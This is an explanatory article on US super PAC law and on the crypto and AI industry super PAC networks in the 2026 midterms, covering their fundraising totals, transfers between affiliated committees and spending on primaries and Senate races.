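# Crypto and AI super PACs in the 2026 US elections

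## What is a super PAC, and what is it allowed to do?

A super PAC is a US political action committee (PAC) that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, and rich individuals, companies, unions and advocacy groups have all used them since. The cryptocurrency and AI industries stood out among the donors in the 2026 elections. Cryptocurrency companies funded a group of super PACs in the hope of friendlier financial law. AI companies and investors funded two rival groups, one seeking light regulation and the other stronger safeguards. By May 2026 the crypto and AI committees had raised a combined total of more than $321 million, according to The Nation's review of their filings.

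The money went mostly into races for Congress. Americans elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two years, along with about a third of the 100 senators, who serve six-year terms. An election held halfway through a president's four-year term, like the one on 3 November 2026, is called a midterm. The parties' candidates face each other in the November vote, known as the general election. Voters choose those candidates months earlier in primaries, on dates that vary by state. (A few states, including California, put everyone on one primary ballot and send the top two forward, whatever their party.) American party leaders mostly cannot pick their candidates, as leaders in many parliamentary systems can, so anyone with money for advertising can try to influence the choice.

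Most House districts lean so far towards one party that forecasters regard the general election as settled. In these safe seats, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. The winner of the Democratic primary in Manhattan's 12th district, for example, can expect to take office in January. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in November, and because the candidates belong to the same party, voters have less to tell them apart. A donor who cares about one bill, and not about which party runs the House, has good reason to spend on primaries.

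### The two rulings of 2010

Federal law used to limit outside spending in two ways. Corporations and unions could not use their own funds for ads urging a vote for or against a federal candidate, and nobody could give more than $5,000 a year to a committee that ran such ads. *Citizens United v. FEC* removed the ban in January 2010, and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* removed the cap two months later. The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects campaign finance reports and enforces the rules.

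Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a hostile film about presidential candidate Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand during the 2008 primaries. It risked legal penalties by doing so. The Supreme Court could have ruled on the film alone, but it struck down the whole ban on corporate independent expenditures, according to the FEC's summary of the case. An independent expenditure is spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate, made without coordinating with any candidate or party.

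The majority reasoned that such a ban suppresses political speech, and that the government may not ration speech according to who the speaker is or how much money the speaker has. It rejected the argument, which the Court had accepted in 1990, that corporate wealth distorts public debate. Preventing corruption remained a legitimate aim, but the Court held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". This idea comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that an ad nobody arranged with the candidate is worth less to the candidate and harder to trade for a favour. The justices kept the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld the rules that make spenders identify themselves.

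SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures and to give more than $5,000 each. A trial judge turned them down in 2008, reasoning that donors to such a group speak only by proxy and that "nominally independent" groups with close party ties had shown in 2004 that they could be used to sell access to politicians. After *Citizens United*, that history no longer mattered legally. According to the FEC, the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else, so the government has no grounds for limiting them. The court upheld the requirement to register and report, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about candidates.

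SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals. The FEC then confirmed in advisory opinions that such committees may also accept unlimited sums from corporations, unions and other political committees.

### What it may do, and where coordination begins

According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may not take money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations. It may give money to other super PACs but not to candidates or parties. Candidates may help it raise money but may personally ask a donor for no more than $5,000 a year.

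Everything else depends on the spending being independent. If a super PAC coordinates an ad with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a gift to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The test in the FEC's *Coordinated communications* has three parts, and an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets all of them. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. Its content must be of a listed kind, such as a call to vote for a candidate, or a mention of a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's own district or state within 90 days of the election. And the payer and the campaign must have dealt with each other in one of several ways:

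- the campaign asked for the ad, or agreed when the payer suggested it;
- the campaign took a material part in decisions about its content, audience, timing or outlet;
- the two sides held a substantial discussion that conveyed the campaign's plans or needs;
- a consultant or former staff member who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days passed on inside information that shaped the ad.

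Coordination does not require a formal agreement, but the exceptions are wide. A super PAC may use anything it finds in a public source, including the candidate's own website. Campaigns therefore post the points they would like outsiders to make, often inside a red border, a practice called redboxing. The exception does not cover an outright request from the campaign, and a super PAC that copies campaign material into its own ad makes a contribution. A consulting firm may also work for both a campaign and a super PAC if a written firewall policy keeps the two teams apart.

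The coordination rules also have a gap for door-to-door canvassing. In 2024 a Texas political committee asked the FEC whether it could pay canvassers and plan their scripts with federal candidates. In *AO 2024-01* (2024), the commission agreed that it could, because leaflets and doorstep scripts are not "public communications" and so fall outside the content part of the coordination test. Giving a candidate the canvassers' data for less than the market price would still count as a gift. Two watchdog groups, CREW (2026) and the Campaign Legal Center, sued on 6 May 2026, asking a court to set the opinion aside.

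Political parties now have more freedom than super PACs to coordinate their spending with candidates. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, which had been $65,300 for most House nominees (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The rules for super PACs did not change, and Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026) doubt that many large donors will leave them. An individual may give a national party's general account only $44,300 a year, and a corporation may give it nothing.

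### Other kinds of political group

An ordinary PAC collects donations of limited size and may give some of the money to candidates. Many belong to a company or union, which can pay the PAC's running costs but must raise its political money from people connected with the company or union, such as executives, shareholders or union members. Tax-exempt "social welfare" organisations, such as Citizens United, are called 501(c)(4)s after the section of the tax code that covers them. They may do some political work and generally do not have to name their donors.

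The term "527" comes from another section of the same code and has two meanings. Strictly, it covers every organisation that exists mainly to influence elections, including super PACs. In everyday use, and in the table, it means a group that stays outside the FEC's system by not calling for votes for or against federal candidates, as several large groups tried to do in 2004.

| | Limits on what donors give | Donor disclosure | Permitted spending |
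|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year from an individual; nothing from corporate or union treasuries | Yes, to the FEC | Up to $5,000 per election to a candidate; independent expenditures |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, to the FEC | Independent expenditures; gifts to other super PACs; nothing to candidates or parties |
| 501(c)(4) | None | Generally no | Ads on issues, independent expenditures and gifts to super PACs, provided politics is not its main activity |
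| 527 outside the FEC system | None under federal law | Yes, to the tax authority | Ads on issues, voter drives, state and local races; no calls to vote for or against a federal candidate |

A hybrid PAC combines two of these forms. As defined in the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)*, it keeps one bank account for contributions to candidates, subject to the ordinary limits, and another for independent spending, without limits.

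A donor can also give to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the original donor may never be disclosed. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes this gap. The gap is one source of dark money, meaning election spending whose original donors are not publicly named.

### One dollar through a network

The large crypto and AI donors fund networks of affiliated committees under common direction, usually a parent fund with one arm for Democratic races and one for Republican races. Leading the Future, the biggest AI network, supports light regulation and a single national AI law. Its Democratic arm is Think Big and its Republican arm is American Mission. Public filings show most of the path its money takes from donors to ads.

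On 22 August 2025 A16Z Capital Management, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million to the parent fund, Leading the Future. The fund's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows the gift on Schedule A, the list of receipts, and attributes half to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, under the rules for partnerships. That is why some lists of top donors name the two men and not the firm. The committee filed the report on 30 January 2026, so the gift did not appear in the FEC's records until five months after it was made.

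The parent then transfers money to its arms. The report's summary page shows $10 million in contributions to other committees by the end of 2025, and committees itemise such payments on Schedule B. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC data, lists $5 million to Think Big and $5 million to American Mission on 15 December 2025, and the same amounts again on 24 February 2026. Each arm also reports the money as a receipt, so a total for the network's fundraising has to exclude these transfers to avoid counting the same money twice.

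Think Big then hires an advertising firm. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), dated 14 February, records $2.42 million paid to Lantern Production Consultants of Sparks, Nevada, for digital ads and direct mail. Of this, about $198,000 went on opposing Alex Bores in Manhattan, and $1.11 million each on supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in two Illinois districts. The signatory certifies, under penalty of perjury, that nobody coordinated the spending with a candidate or party.

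These reports arrive much faster than the lists of donors, so voters can see which committee is advertising before they can see who has recently paid for it. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before an election, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the threshold falls to $1,000.

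On 10 June, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $100,000 to Lantern for "television advertising" naming Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman from upstate New York whom the group supported. The FEC form identifies the payee but not the stations that ran the ad, which can be found in the political files that broadcasters post with the Federal Communications Commission. The ad must carry a disclaimer naming the committee that paid for it, which is Think Big rather than Leading the Future or Andreessen Horowitz. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* contends that routing nearly all of an arm's money through one newly formed company breaks the reporting rules.

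Nobody can tell whether the $100,000 came from Andreessen Horowitz or from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman, because the parent fund pooled their money. The Brockmans gave the fund another $25 million between them in September 2025. But by 14 October 2026, $24.5 million of Think Big's $25.03 million had come from the parent fund, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

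Public First, the rival AI network, is headed by Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, although the AI company Anthropic has announced its own donations. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and $7.9 million to its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The filings for these transfers do not show who funded Public First Action. Leading the Future also has an affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's publication, lists that group's donors as undisclosed.

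### How large outside groups usually are

Most super PACs are small. The FEC's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026) counts 2,052 super PACs in 2025, with combined receipts of $1.10 billion. The average is about $540,000 each, but the typical committee has much less because a few very large ones hold a large share. Some well-established super PACs also take in modest sums. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2025) lists receipts for the first half of 2025 of $745,000 for the conservative House Freedom Action and $4.2 million for the environmentalist LCV Victory Fund.

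Two super PACs, the Senate Leadership Fund and the Congressional Leadership Fund, have ties to Republican leaders in Congress, and two others, Senate Majority PAC and House Majority PAC, have ties to Democratic leaders. Each of the four spent more than $100 million on the 2022 midterms, and the two Republican funds each spent more than $200 million. They work mainly on competitive general elections that could decide control of the House or Senate.

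Super PACs outside that group used to spend far less. Their midterm record before 2026 was the $69 million that Club for Growth Action, a free-market conservative group, spent in the 2022 cycle, according to *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Set up to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (Moore, 2026). At the end of 2025, before any of the 2026 primaries, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had $96 million in cash, and the crypto industry's Fairshake had $191 million.

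## What does the figure of $321 million count?

David Moore, a reporter on money in politics, wrote in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (The Nation, 21 May 2026) that super PACs funded by the two industries had "amassed" more than $321 million in the 2026 cycle, the two-year period from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026 over which federal committees add up their money. The total covers 14 federal and state super PACs and is based on filings through the end of March.

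The line under the article's headline gives $322 million where the text gives $321 million, which may be only rounding. The same line says the groups amassed the money "in 2026", but most of it came in earlier. Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, took in $132.8 million during 2025, according to the FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026). Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that its donors gave a total of $380 in the first five months of 2026. The committee's other income in those months was $2.7 million in bank interest.

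The state super PACs are harder to account for because Moore attributes the total to FEC filings, while committees that work only in state elections report to state agencies. The article also doesn't list the 14 committees with their amounts, so readers can't add them up to check the total.

### Raised, pledged, held, transferred and spent

News stories about this money use at least five different amounts, often under the same few words ("war chest" is a favourite). Leading the Future, the AI network that wants light regulation, shows how far apart they can be. At the end of March 2026:

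- It had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliated groups, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in mid-April. Announced totals can include pledges that donors have yet to pay, and money in nonprofits that do not file with the FEC.
- The parent fund had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), which works from FEC data.
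- It had transferred $23 million to other groups: $10 million each to its arms, Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to a state committee called American Mission Florida.
- It held $51.1 million in cash.
- It had spent nothing at all on independent expenditures, because its arms buy the ads.

Moore puts the group's cash at around $70 million on the same date, which is closer to what it had raised than to what it held. In January, Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) used "raised" in its headline for an amount that its text described as cash on hand.

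"Spent" is even more ambiguous. Transformer lists $24.4 million as Leading the Future's total spending, but nearly all of that is the $23 million in transfers. "Spent" can also describe a donor's contribution to a super PAC, even if the super PAC leaves the money in the bank. In February, White (2026) wrote in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that the crypto industry had "dumped" at least $288 million into the midterms. The pro-crypto super PACs had by then spent about $3 million on elections.

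### Money that turns up twice

Adding up the receipts of every committee in a network counts transfers between them twice. By the end of March, Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million and Think Big had raised $10.5 million, for a total of $86 million. But $10 million of Think Big's money had come from Leading the Future, so outside donors had given the two committees $76 million.

The FEC's ranking of super PACs by receipts doesn't adjust for such transfers, since it treats each committee separately. Its 2025 list has Leading the Future at $50.3 million, Think Big at $5.5 million and American Mission at $5.25 million. These add up to $61.1 million, which includes $10 million counted a second time. The networks also report their payments differently. Fairshake enters them on the line for transfers to affiliated committees, while Leading the Future uses the line for contributions to other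 committees, so anyone who checked only one line would miss the other network's payments.

The possible error grows as the election approaches and the parent PACs transfer more money to their affiliates. Fairshake sent its affiliates $50 million in the first five months of 2026, including $24 million in May. Leading the Future sent another $20 million to its two affiliates between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

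Money left over from an earlier election can also inflate a total. Fairshake finished 2024 with $64,244,198 in cash, according to the FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Cash on Hand* (2025). It could spend this money on the 2026 elections, so an estimate of the network's resources should include it. But donors gave it in the previous cycle, so a count of 2024 fundraising already includes it. Follow the Crypto, the tracker that White ran before expanding it to cover AI, listed $193.4 million for Fairshake and divided it into $129.2 million in new contributions and $64.2 million carried over from 2024.

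In August 2025 Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, the brothers who run the crypto exchange Gemini, gave 188.4547 Bitcoin to their own super PAC, the Digital Freedom Fund. Bitcoin was trading at roughly $114,000, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Slump Cuts Millions From Winklevoss Super-PAC Donation* (2026), so the gift was worth about $21.5 million that day. By 31 December the price had dropped, and the super PAC had not sold the Bitcoin. Each $10,000 fall in the price cuts the gift's value by about $1.9 million, but the amount recorded in the receipts doesn't change. At the end of March the Digital Freedom Fund had reported raising more than $22 million but, by Moore's account, held less than $1 million in cash.

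Some gifts of cryptocurrency also appear two or even three times in the FEC's database, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*. The FEC offsets each duplicate with a matching disbursement, so the committee's cash balance is correct but its receipts are overstated.

### Rebuilding the total

These corrections make it possible to get fairly close to Moore's number. Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, published a table that separates donors' money from transfers for eight crypto and AI committees. Most of the figures in the table below come from there. The figure for Leading the Future is Transformer's total. The figure for Fairshake is the $135 million in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026), because Duong's $106.2 million is lower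 than the FEC's figure for 2025 alone. Duong describes the fundraising as coming from donors in crypto, AI and finance, which may explain the shortfall. The figure for Public First, the AI network that wants stronger safeguards, comes from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the last two are announced amounts that Moore reported.

| Committee | New money from outside the network | Received from the parent fund | Evidence for the new money |
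|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | $135.0 million | none | Federal filings |
| Defend American Jobs (Fairshake, Republican races) | $0.35 million | $9 million | Federal filings |
| Protect Progress (Fairshake, Democratic races) | $0.35 million | $4 million | Federal filings |
| Digital Freedom Fund | $22.4 million | none | Federal filings; mostly unsold Bitcoin |
| Fellowship PAC | $11.0 million | none | Federal filings |
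| Leading the Future | $75.5 million | none | Federal filings |
| Think Big | $0.5 million | $10 million | Federal filings |
| American Mission | $0.25 million | $10 million | Federal filings |
| *Subtotal, eight committees* | *$245.4 million* | *$33 million* | |
| Public First's three super PACs | $9.1 million | not separated | Federal filings, as listed in June |
| You Can Push Back | $3.5 million | none | Announcement |
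| Meta's two state groups | $65.0 million | none | Announcement |
| *Total* | *$323.0 million* | | |

The total is within $2 million of Moore's, and the rows cover 14 groups, the same number Moore gives. This may be the right reconstruction, but it depends on including $65 million that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had pledged to two groups for promoting candidates in state elections. One of those groups is a 527 organisation, not a super PAC.

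Excluding Meta and including the $64.2 million that Fairshake carried over from 2024 gives a total of $322.2 million, which fits almost as well. Without a list of the 14 committees, we can't tell whether Moore counted Meta or the carryover, or whether the figure includes some of the $33 million in transfers. Meta is more likely, given the reference to state super PACs.

Either way, donors had probably given federal super PACs closer to $255 million than $321 million in new money by the end of March. If the $321 million includes Meta's pledge, about a fifth of the total was meant for state politics rather than races for Congress.

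### Why other counts differ

The nearest comparison is from April, when the Financial Times found that crypto and AI political committees had raised about $250 million over the previous year, according to a summary by the website AI Directory. That is close to the subtotal in the table, as expected if the newspaper used only federal filings and excluded transfers and old balances.

Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, has a wider scope. In June, Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI PACs* listed 32 committees with $269.5 million in new contributions and $70.5 million carried over, for a total of $340 million. They had spent about $91.6 million of this on independent expenditures, which left $248.4 million. Duong gives a similar figure, $274 million, for money raised by all crypto and AI committees in the cycle. The figures for new federal money therefore agree reasonably well, and a total well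 above $300 million must include something else.

Many of the spending figures that other people quote come from White's tracker, which downloads most of its data from the FEC. White decides by hand which companies and people to include. A company qualifies if crypto or AI makes up a meaningful part of its business, and a person qualifies as a senior employee or major investor. White acknowledges in the tracker's FAQ that these are judgment calls. The tracker removes duplicate gifts of cryptocurrency where White finds them. It does not cover state campaign finance, because each state has its own system, and it does not try to estimate money that nobody reports to the FEC, according to White's *Colophon*. White openly criticises both industries, but the code and underlying data are public, so a sceptic can check the totals.

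The tracker also combines figures from different dates. Because spending is reported sooner than donations, a committee can appear to have spent more than it raised. In June, the tracker's page for the Public First network listed $9.1 million raised and $10.9 million spent. Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the Leading the Future network, is a more extreme case. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures by 1 December, but the super PAC's latest financial report, which ran to 30 September, listed no receipts.

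Some of the totals are larger because they include pledges. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) covered crypto alone and appeared in October, months before any total for crypto and AI together reached $250 million. Bloomberg used public statements as well as filings. Fairshake had about $140 million in July, the Winklevoss Bitcoin was worth around $21 million, and the new Fellowship PAC had announced $100 million in September. These add up to $261 million, so Bloomberg probably counted the full amount that Fellowship had announced. Fellowship's first report, in January, disclosed no money. Its first report to name any donors listed $11 million, as White (2026) noted.

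On the AI side, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) listed, as of June, more than $237 million raised by 17 groups. Federal filings show about $85 million for the AI super PACs in the table above. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, also uses tax records and other public sources, which must account for most of the difference.

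Other totals count money by donor instead of by committee. White's February total of $288 million for crypto counted gifts to candidates and to super PACs with no particular interest in crypto, including $74 million for committees allied with President Trump. By June, Citation Needed's *About* listed a total of $408.1 million, using the same approach but adding AI companies and their executives. This is a fair measure of what people in the two industries gave to federal politics, but a poor measure of what the crypto and AI super PACs had available.

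Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published the largest figure, $517 million, in June. It covers corporations in every industry. Crypto, AI and Big Tech, and online betting companies gave $294 million of it, and only about $133 million of that went to Fairshake and Leading the Future. Public Citizen counted gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and hybrid PACs, so its total excludes the $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave to Leading the Future. The total includes the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, but would have excluded it if Public Citizen had credited the money to the firm's two founders, as some lists do.

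### What the $321 million leaves out

The biggest gap in the figure is money held by nonprofits. Axios quoted Brad Carson, one of the leaders of Public First Action, as saying that his group alone had more than $50 million in cash in April. Outsiders cannot confidently say how much is held by Build American AI or by the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a similar nonprofit affiliated with Fairshake.

Nonprofits can also move money into super PACs. The nonprofit Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, between April and June. A count of super PAC money at the end of March would exclude that sum and a count three months later would include it, though the transfer did not change the network's total. A researcher who added the nonprofit's cash to a later super PAC total could count the same money twice, a problem that also affects Think Big.

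Moore mentions several large pledges separately. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the Trump administration's AI policy, promised to spend more than $100 million, and the Fellowship PAC had yet to show $89 million of the $100 million it promised. Adding these sums to the $321 million would wrongly treat them as money already received. Duong counts $6.95 million in election spending by the Fellowship PAC through late July.

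The total also excludes direct gifts to candidates and parties, and the industries' money for Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Moore's article lists MAGA Inc.'s $347.8 million in cash separately.

### How much the groups spent in the end

By the morning of the election, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $249.5 million on 171 federal contests, according to White's calculations from FEC filings in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Crypto groups spent $170.5 million of that and AI groups spent $79 million. The total is close to the Financial Times's April figure of $250 million by coincidence, since the newspaper counted money raised rather than spent.

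The spending comes to about 73 per cent of the $340 million that the tracked committees had raised or carried over by June. The true share is somewhat lower, since donors kept giving over the summer and autumn. A super PAC can keep unspent money for the next election instead of returning it to donors, as Fairshake did after 2024.

Rough estimates put all advertising for the midterms at over $11 billion, which would make the crypto and AI share a little over 2 per cent. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two figures cover different spending. Advertising totals generally include races for governor and other state offices, as well as ads bought by candidates and parties, and they are based on tracking airtime and online ads. White's figure covers only federal races and comes from spending reports, which also include direct mail and other costs that ad tracking would miss.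 A national percentage also doesn't show how unevenly the groups spent. About a quarter of their total, $64.2 million, went into a single Senate race in Ohio.

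## How did crypto companies build the model, and what do they want?

Most of that Ohio money came from Fairshake, which had already spent $40.1 million on a Senate race there in 2024, its first election. Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023, four months after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the industry's best-known donor. *Cryptobros United* (Claypool, 2024) puts his disclosed spending on the 2022 midterms at more than $40 million, mainly to help Democrats. He later claimed to have given Republicans about as much through groups that hide their donors. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

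The following month, a group of crypto companies and investors announced that they had committed $78 million to Fairshake, as Weiss reported in *Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz, Circle among heavyweight donors committing $78 million* (2023). They have said little about how the network formed. The profile *Fairshake* reports that the founders recruited at least two people who had helped run an earlier crypto campaign operation, and that the companies won't discuss who hired whom. White names Chris Lehane, a political consultant on Coinbase's board, as one of the people who helped establish the network. When Coinbase employees questioned whether a bloc of crypto voters existed, Lehane reportedly told them that they would invent one.

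Three companies have supplied most of the money. Coinbase runs the largest American exchange for buying and selling crypto tokens. Ripple Labs sells payment technology and owns a large amount of a token called XRP. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both.

| Donor to the Fairshake network | For the 2024 elections | For the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | $48.5 million | $64.3 million |
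| Ripple | $48.0 million | $48.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $47.0 million | $24.0 million |
| *Network total* | *$202.9 million* | *$147.1 million* |

Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) gives the 2024 figures for Coinbase, Ripple and the whole network. The 2024 figure for Andreessen Horowitz comes from the firm's own a16z crypto post, *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*. The 2026 figures come from Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Coinbase's 2026 total includes $23 million in Bitcoin that it gave in December 2024, a few weeks after the 2024 election.

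Fairshake has come to depend more on these three donors, which gave about 70 per cent of its money for 2024 and more than 90 per cent for 2026. Jump Crypto, a trading firm, gave $15 million for 2024, but no donor outside the three has given much more than $1 million since.

Large companies usually give to funds allied with a party, most often the Republicans, but the crypto companies built their own fund. By the end of June 2024, the industry had given 44 per cent of all corporate money going to super PACs and hybrid PACs for that year's elections, according to Public Citizen. Public Citizen also joined a complaint to the FEC about one of the gifts, $25 million from Coinbase, arguing that Coinbase had a contract with the US Marshals Service and so fell under the ban on donations from federal contractors. Coinbase denied breaking the law.

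### The method

In 2024 the crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 House and Senate seats, according to White. More than half went into the Senate races in Ohio, California, Michigan and Arizona. Their method was to build a fund too big to ignore, publicly defeat a few opponents, reward allies in both parties, and make sure everyone in Congress heard about it.

Some candidates seem to have reacted to Fairshake's fund before it spent anything on their races. Claypool notes that David Trone and Angela Alsobrooks, the leading candidates in Maryland's Democratic Senate primary, had said almost nothing about crypto until Fairshake promised to enter the race, and that both then expressed support for it. In Montana, Fairshake said it would spend money but not which candidate it would support. Jon Tester, the state's Democratic senator, had said of crypto, "I see no reason why this stuff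 should exist". He then voted for a measure the industry wanted, and by August Fairshake had announced no plans to oppose him. Critics treat this as proof that the threat worked. It may have, but Tester was also seeking re-election in a state Trump had won, which gave him reason enough to move away from the Biden administration on regulation.

Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who ran in California's Senate primary in March 2024. It reportedly saw her as a future ally of Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in the Senate. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 opposing Porter and nothing supporting her rivals, according to Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*. The first ad attacked her fundraising, and her campaign called it a "scheme to mislead voters", CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate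 Katie Porter* (2024) reported. Google later removed one of the ads for violating its advertising policies. Fairshake also bought social media ads aimed at crypto owners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

Porter came third, one place short of advancing to the general election. But she finished about 16 points behind second place, and $10 million of ads is unlikely to account for a gap that wide in a state as big as California.

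The Ohio campaign cost four times as much. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles much of the legislation the industry wanted, and had called crypto tokens "speculative products run by reckless companies". In March, Fairshake's spokesperson, Josh Vlasto, said the group had not decided whether to support or oppose Brown. In August it promised $12 million for the Republican, Bernie Moreno, a former car dealer who had started a business based on blockchain, the shared record of transactions on which a crypto token runs. By November the total had reached $40.1 million. Moreno won by less than four points, so the money may have mattered, but Brown would have struggled anyway because Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day. Ohio drew large sums of crypto money again in 2026 because Brown ran again.

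Fairshake spent about $10 million each on two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won their Senate races. As House members, both had voted in May 2024 for a bill to give a friendlier agency more authority over crypto, despite the Biden administration's opposition. Slotkin's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had expected the industry's support. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched, publishes grades for politicians. According to White, Rogers complained that "the price to go from an 'F' to an 'A'" was apparently $3 million. In the House, Fairshake promised $25 million to nine Democrats and nine Republicans.

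The industry began publicizing Porter's defeat as soon as the California votes were in. When she blamed billionaires for it, Vlasto replied, "Thank you, Katie Porter, for giving Fairshake credit for your loss." Ten days after the primary, Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024) described the industry using the defeat to warn other candidates. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, wrote that "attacking crypto means risking your seat".

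Crypto super PACs got the outcome they wanted in 36 of the 42 primaries they had entered by late summer 2024, and CoinDesk's *Crypto Cash Fueled 53 Members of the Next U.S. Congress* (2024) counted their winners in November. But some of the winners didn't need the help. The network spent $118,034 on Tom Emmer, a senior House Republican from Minnesota, and $46,160 on Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat first elected in 1998.

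Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, claimed a much larger victory, counting more than 219 "pro-crypto" members of Congress and declaring that "the crypto voter has spoken", The Intercept (2024) reported. That is a stretch, because Fairshake's main ads did not mention crypto, and a Federal Reserve survey found that about 7 per cent of Americans had held or used it in 2023. Lawmakers had a more practical reason to pay attention, since Fairshake announced on 4 November 2024, the day before the election, that it already had $78 million in cash and commitments for 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase and a16z lead $78 million Fairshake fund*.

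### New groups, and a turn towards Republicans

Fairshake's support for candidates from both parties annoyed people in each. Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor, broke with the group in 2024 because it backed Moreno, and Republicans complained about its spending in support of Slotkin and Gallego. After the election, some of the industry's Trump supporters set up their own groups.

Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss gave Fairshake $5 million for 2024 but nothing for 2026. They instead gave Bitcoin to the Digital Freedom Fund, which promises to help Trump make America "the crypto capital of the world". The exchange Kraken also switched, giving the new fund $1 million. Although the fund is large on paper, Duong found that it had spent nothing on elections by 28 July 2026.

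The Fellowship PAC received $10 million of its $11 million from Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm. Howard Lutnick ran Cantor until he became Trump's commerce secretary, and his sons now control it. Duong links the PAC to Tether, a crypto company. Cantor looks after much of the US government debt that backs Tether's token. The PAC mostly supports Republicans and spent $500,000 on Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, but it also helped Ritchie Torres, a pro-crypto Democrat from New York.

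Two smaller groups have narrower aims. First Principles Digital, which has ties to the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, supports only Republicans. The first candidate it chose was Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate again. The Commonwealth Unity Fund supports only John Deaton, a lawyer who defended holders of Ripple's token and has twice run for the Senate in Massachusetts.

In the 2026 elections, the crypto super PACs spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, according to White. These figures include attack ads, which White credits to the party that benefits. The $45 million overstates the industry's support for Democrats, since it includes $10 million of ads against one candidate in a Democratic primary in Illinois. The super PACs spent no more than about $1 million to help any Democrat in a general election, a tenth of what they spent to help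 each of Slotkin and Gallego in 2024.

The new partisan groups explain little of this shift, because Fairshake did about nine-tenths of the spending. According to Citation Needed's figures, Fairshake still spent $30.5 million on ads supporting Democrats, but it spent $35.7 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. A Republican who voted against the industry therefore had less to fear from Fairshake than a Democrat who did the same.

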